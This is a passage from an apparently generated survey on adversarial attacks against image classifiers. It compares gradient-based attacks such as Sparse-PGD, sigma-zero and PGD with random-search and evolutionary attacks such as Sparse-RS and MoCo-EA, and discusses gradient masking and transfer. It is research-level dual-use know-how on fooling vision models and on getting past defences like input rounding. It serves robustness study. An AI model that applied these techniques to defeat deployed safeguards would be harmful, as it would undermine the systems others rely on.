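The last row of the table is the best evidence so far that gradient-based attacks miss some adversarial examples. On at least 39% of all test images, Sparse-RS found 20 pixels it could change to fool the classifier and Sparse-PGD did not, although both ran for 10,000 iterations. Zhong and Liu call this gradient masking. Training on Sparse-PGD examples had made the gradients misleading without removing all the adversarial examples.

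Gradients may be less misleading for a gradient attack that the network was not trained against. In a similar test on 500 images from a 100-class version of ImageNet, the network kept 77.8% accuracy under Sparse-PGD and 61.4% under Sparse-RS. Under SAIF, another gradient attack that changes only a few pixels, it kept 69.0%, about halfway between the two.

Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, used gradients to search for the smallest number of changed values instead of fixing the number in advance. The exact count has no useful gradient, so they replaced it with a smooth approximation:

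count ≈ Σᵢ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001

A change of 0.5 counts as 0.996 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. The attack follows the combined gradient of this count and the classifier's loss. After each step, it sets every change below a threshold to zero. The threshold rises while the image fools the network and falls otherwise.

The researchers tested σ-zero on 18 networks in almost 450 comparisons. They report that it outperformed all competing sparse attacks in success rate, number of changed values and efficiency. In the comparison with Sparse-RS, they gave σ-zero 1,000 steps of one forward and one backward pass each, and gave Sparse-RS 2,000 forward passes. This roughly equalizes the computation but may understate what random search can find, because Zhong and Liu saw Sparse-RS still improving at 10,000 queries.

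### Why tiles produce smooth perturbations

Perturbations also differ in frequency. A high-frequency perturbation may switch between lighter and darker at every pixel, while a low-frequency one changes gradually across the image. Attacks that perturb an image in tiles produce mostly low frequencies, since all the pixels in a tile change together.

If an attack changes each 8×8-pixel tile by a single random amount, about 82% of the pattern's power (the sum of its squared changes) lies in waves at least 8 pixels long in both directions, compared with about 6% if it changes every pixel independently. The optimizer has limited influence on this, because even a chessboard, the finest pattern the tiles allow, has two-thirds of its power in these long waves. CMA-ES, a genetic algorithm and PGD would therefore all produce smooth perturbations on the same tiles.

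*Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) restricted two very different black-box attacks, NES and the label-only boundary attack, to low frequencies and found that both worked. It argues that adversarial directions may be much more common among smooth perturbations than among all perturbations. If so, restricting random proposals to low frequencies would help any attack that uses them, since more of the proposals would be useful.

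An attacker who can compute gradients has less need to restrict the search to smooth perturbations. According to *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019), restricting gradient attacks to low frequencies did not make them faster on undefended ImageNet networks, and the resulting perturbations did not transfer better between such networks. Smooth perturbations therefore seem to make black-box attacks more efficient mainly by making the search easier.

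The results were different for defended networks. Adversarially trained ImageNet networks and winning defences from a 2017 competition were about as vulnerable to low-frequency attacks as undefended networks were. The paper concludes that the defences had reduced vulnerability mainly at other frequencies. As with few-pixel examples, the smooth ones exposed a gap in adversarial training, but gradients could also find them under the same restriction.

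The gap does not exist in every adversarially trained network. Meunier and colleagues attacked one on CIFAR-10 with CMA-ES, and the attack succeeded less often with the coarsest tiles they tried than with finer ones.

### Do the examples transfer equally well?

A black-box attack might find more general weaknesses because it does not use the details of one network, or it might exploit quirks of the network it queries. Zhong and Liu tested this by making 20-pixel perturbations on one CIFAR-10 network and trying them on another:

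| Success rate | VGG11 to ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 to VGG11 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse-RS | 28.4% | 37.4% |
| Sparse-PGD, selected pixels updated | 43.9% | 48.0% |
| Sparse-PGD, all pixels updated | 40.0% | 56.7% |

The gradient examples transferred better in both directions. Zhong and Liu chose Sparse-PGD's step sizes specially for this test, which may have helped its examples transfer. Even so, the result doesn't support the idea that random search finds more general weaknesses.

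Kotyan and Vargas compared how well examples from their few-pixel and threshold attacks transfer between networks. Most differences between the norms disappeared, though few-pixel examples transferred somewhat less well than most threshold examples. Kotyan and Vargas suggest that the positions of vulnerable pixels are more specific to one network than small changes to the whole image are. They did not compare transfer from CMA-ES and PGD under the same norm, which would have shown whether the optimizer affects transfer.

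### Separate islands or one region?

Repeated searches on one image can end at different perturbations, as Mądry and colleagues found with PGD and Zarzecki and Arabas found with a local search. But two peaks of the loss belong to the same adversarial region, and are not isolated kinds of example, if every perturbation on some path between them also fools the network.

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *MoCo-EA*, looked for such paths. They ran PGD twice on an image from different random starts and joined the two perturbations, δ₁ and δ₂, with a Bézier curve:

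B(t) = (1 − t)² δ₁ + 2t(1 − t) δ_c + t² δ₂

As t goes from 0 to 1, the curve runs from δ₁ to δ₂. The control point δ_c determines how the curve bends. This point starts halfway between the two ends, and gradient steps then move it to raise the average loss along the curve.

In 25 tests on CIFAR-10, every sampled point on the curves fooled the network under the L-infinity and L2 norms, as did 99.9% of points under L1. The curves did equally well on ImageNet. For a single image, however, straight lines worked nearly as well as curves. On ImageNet, every sampled point on the lines fooled the network under L-infinity and L2, as did 97.6% under L1.

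Curved paths worked better than straight ones in a harder test, where each point had to fool the network on two different images. On ImageNet, at least 98.6% of points on the curved paths did so, compared with 12% to 37% on the straight ones.

These results suggest that PGD examples for an undefended network usually lie in one connected region. The single-image tests used only pictures of cats, and PGD usually pushes a perturbation well past the decision boundary, which leaves room for a path between two examples. A robust network might have smaller, separate regions. Every curve also joined two PGD perturbations. Joining an evolved perturbation to a PGD one would test more directly whether evolution finds examples in a separate region.

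### Crossover along a curve

Kim and colleagues then used the curves in an evolutionary attack, also called MoCo-EA. It joins the parents with a curve, adjusts the curve's control point with five gradient steps, and chooses one child from each half of the curve. GenAttack's crossover instead mixes the parents entry by entry, which can break up a pattern that works. The rest of MoCo-EA is an ordinary evolutionary loop with a population of 30.

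The table gives success rates and average queries, with failed attacks included in the averages:

| | Ordinary crossover | Curve crossover |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 93.3%, 12,329 | 100%, 628 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 6.7%, 28,052 | 100%, 513 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity | 83.3%, 16,446 | 100%, 375 |
| ImageNet, L2 | 13.3%, 26,103 | 100%, 375 |

The improvement is large, but the new crossover uses gradients, unlike the old one, and the query counts leave out the gradient calculations. One generation of MoCo-EA takes 345 forward passes and the equivalent of 225 backward passes, while a 40-step PGD attack takes about 40 of each.

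On ImageNet, the attack succeeded after one generation in every L-infinity and L2 test. Evolution had almost no chance to improve the population, so the success must have come mostly from the gradient steps. A fair control would give the same number of gradient steps to PGD from several random starts.

Kim and colleagues compared MoCo-EA with gradient attacks on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. MoCo-EA succeeded on 40.5% of 8,703 images, AutoAttack on 40.3% and PGD on 39.6%, so MoCo-EA led AutoAttack by about 17 images. On a robust ImageNet network, MoCo-EA succeeded on 47 of 100 images and the best gradient-based attack on 43, but 100 images are too few to show a reliable difference.

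They also report that points along the curves transfer better to other images than the ends do. On CIFAR-10 under the L-infinity norm, the average end point fooled the network on 20.3% of new images, while at least one of 50 points on the curve fooled it on 34.7%. A single point on the curve worked on about 25%, so much of the gain comes from having 50 tries. Adding 25 more images to the optimization raised the single-point figure to about 54%, but that gain came from the extra images.

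### Where a population has an advantage

When Kim and colleagues rounded every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 0.2 before classification, MoCo-EA succeeded on 53.8% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 13.5% for PGD. Almost no gradient passed through the rounding step, so the control point could hardly move and the curves must have been close to straight lines. Selection, mutation and blending of parents therefore probably accounted for most of the successes.

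The experiment still doesn't rule out that gradients could find these examples. The listed comparisons leave out the known workaround of computing the gradient as if there were no rounding. AutoAttack's reported success rate of 0.0% is also suspicious, because it normally includes Square Attack, which needs no gradients.

The edit distance that Khare and colleagues maximized in speech recognition has no useful gradient, but a tester with full access to the recognizer could use a smoother loss instead. The case for evolution is stronger when there is no such workaround, as in Xu and colleagues' work on malware, where the search had to produce PDF files that still ran.

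Populations also help a tester who wants many different failures. Restarting PGD gives different perturbations, but the method doesn't make them differ in ways that matter to the tester. An evolutionary search can be designed to produce such differences, as Nguyen and colleagues did for classes and Khare and colleagues did for trade-offs between errors and sound quality. With gradients, the tester would have to choose each class or trade-off in advance and run a separate attack for it.
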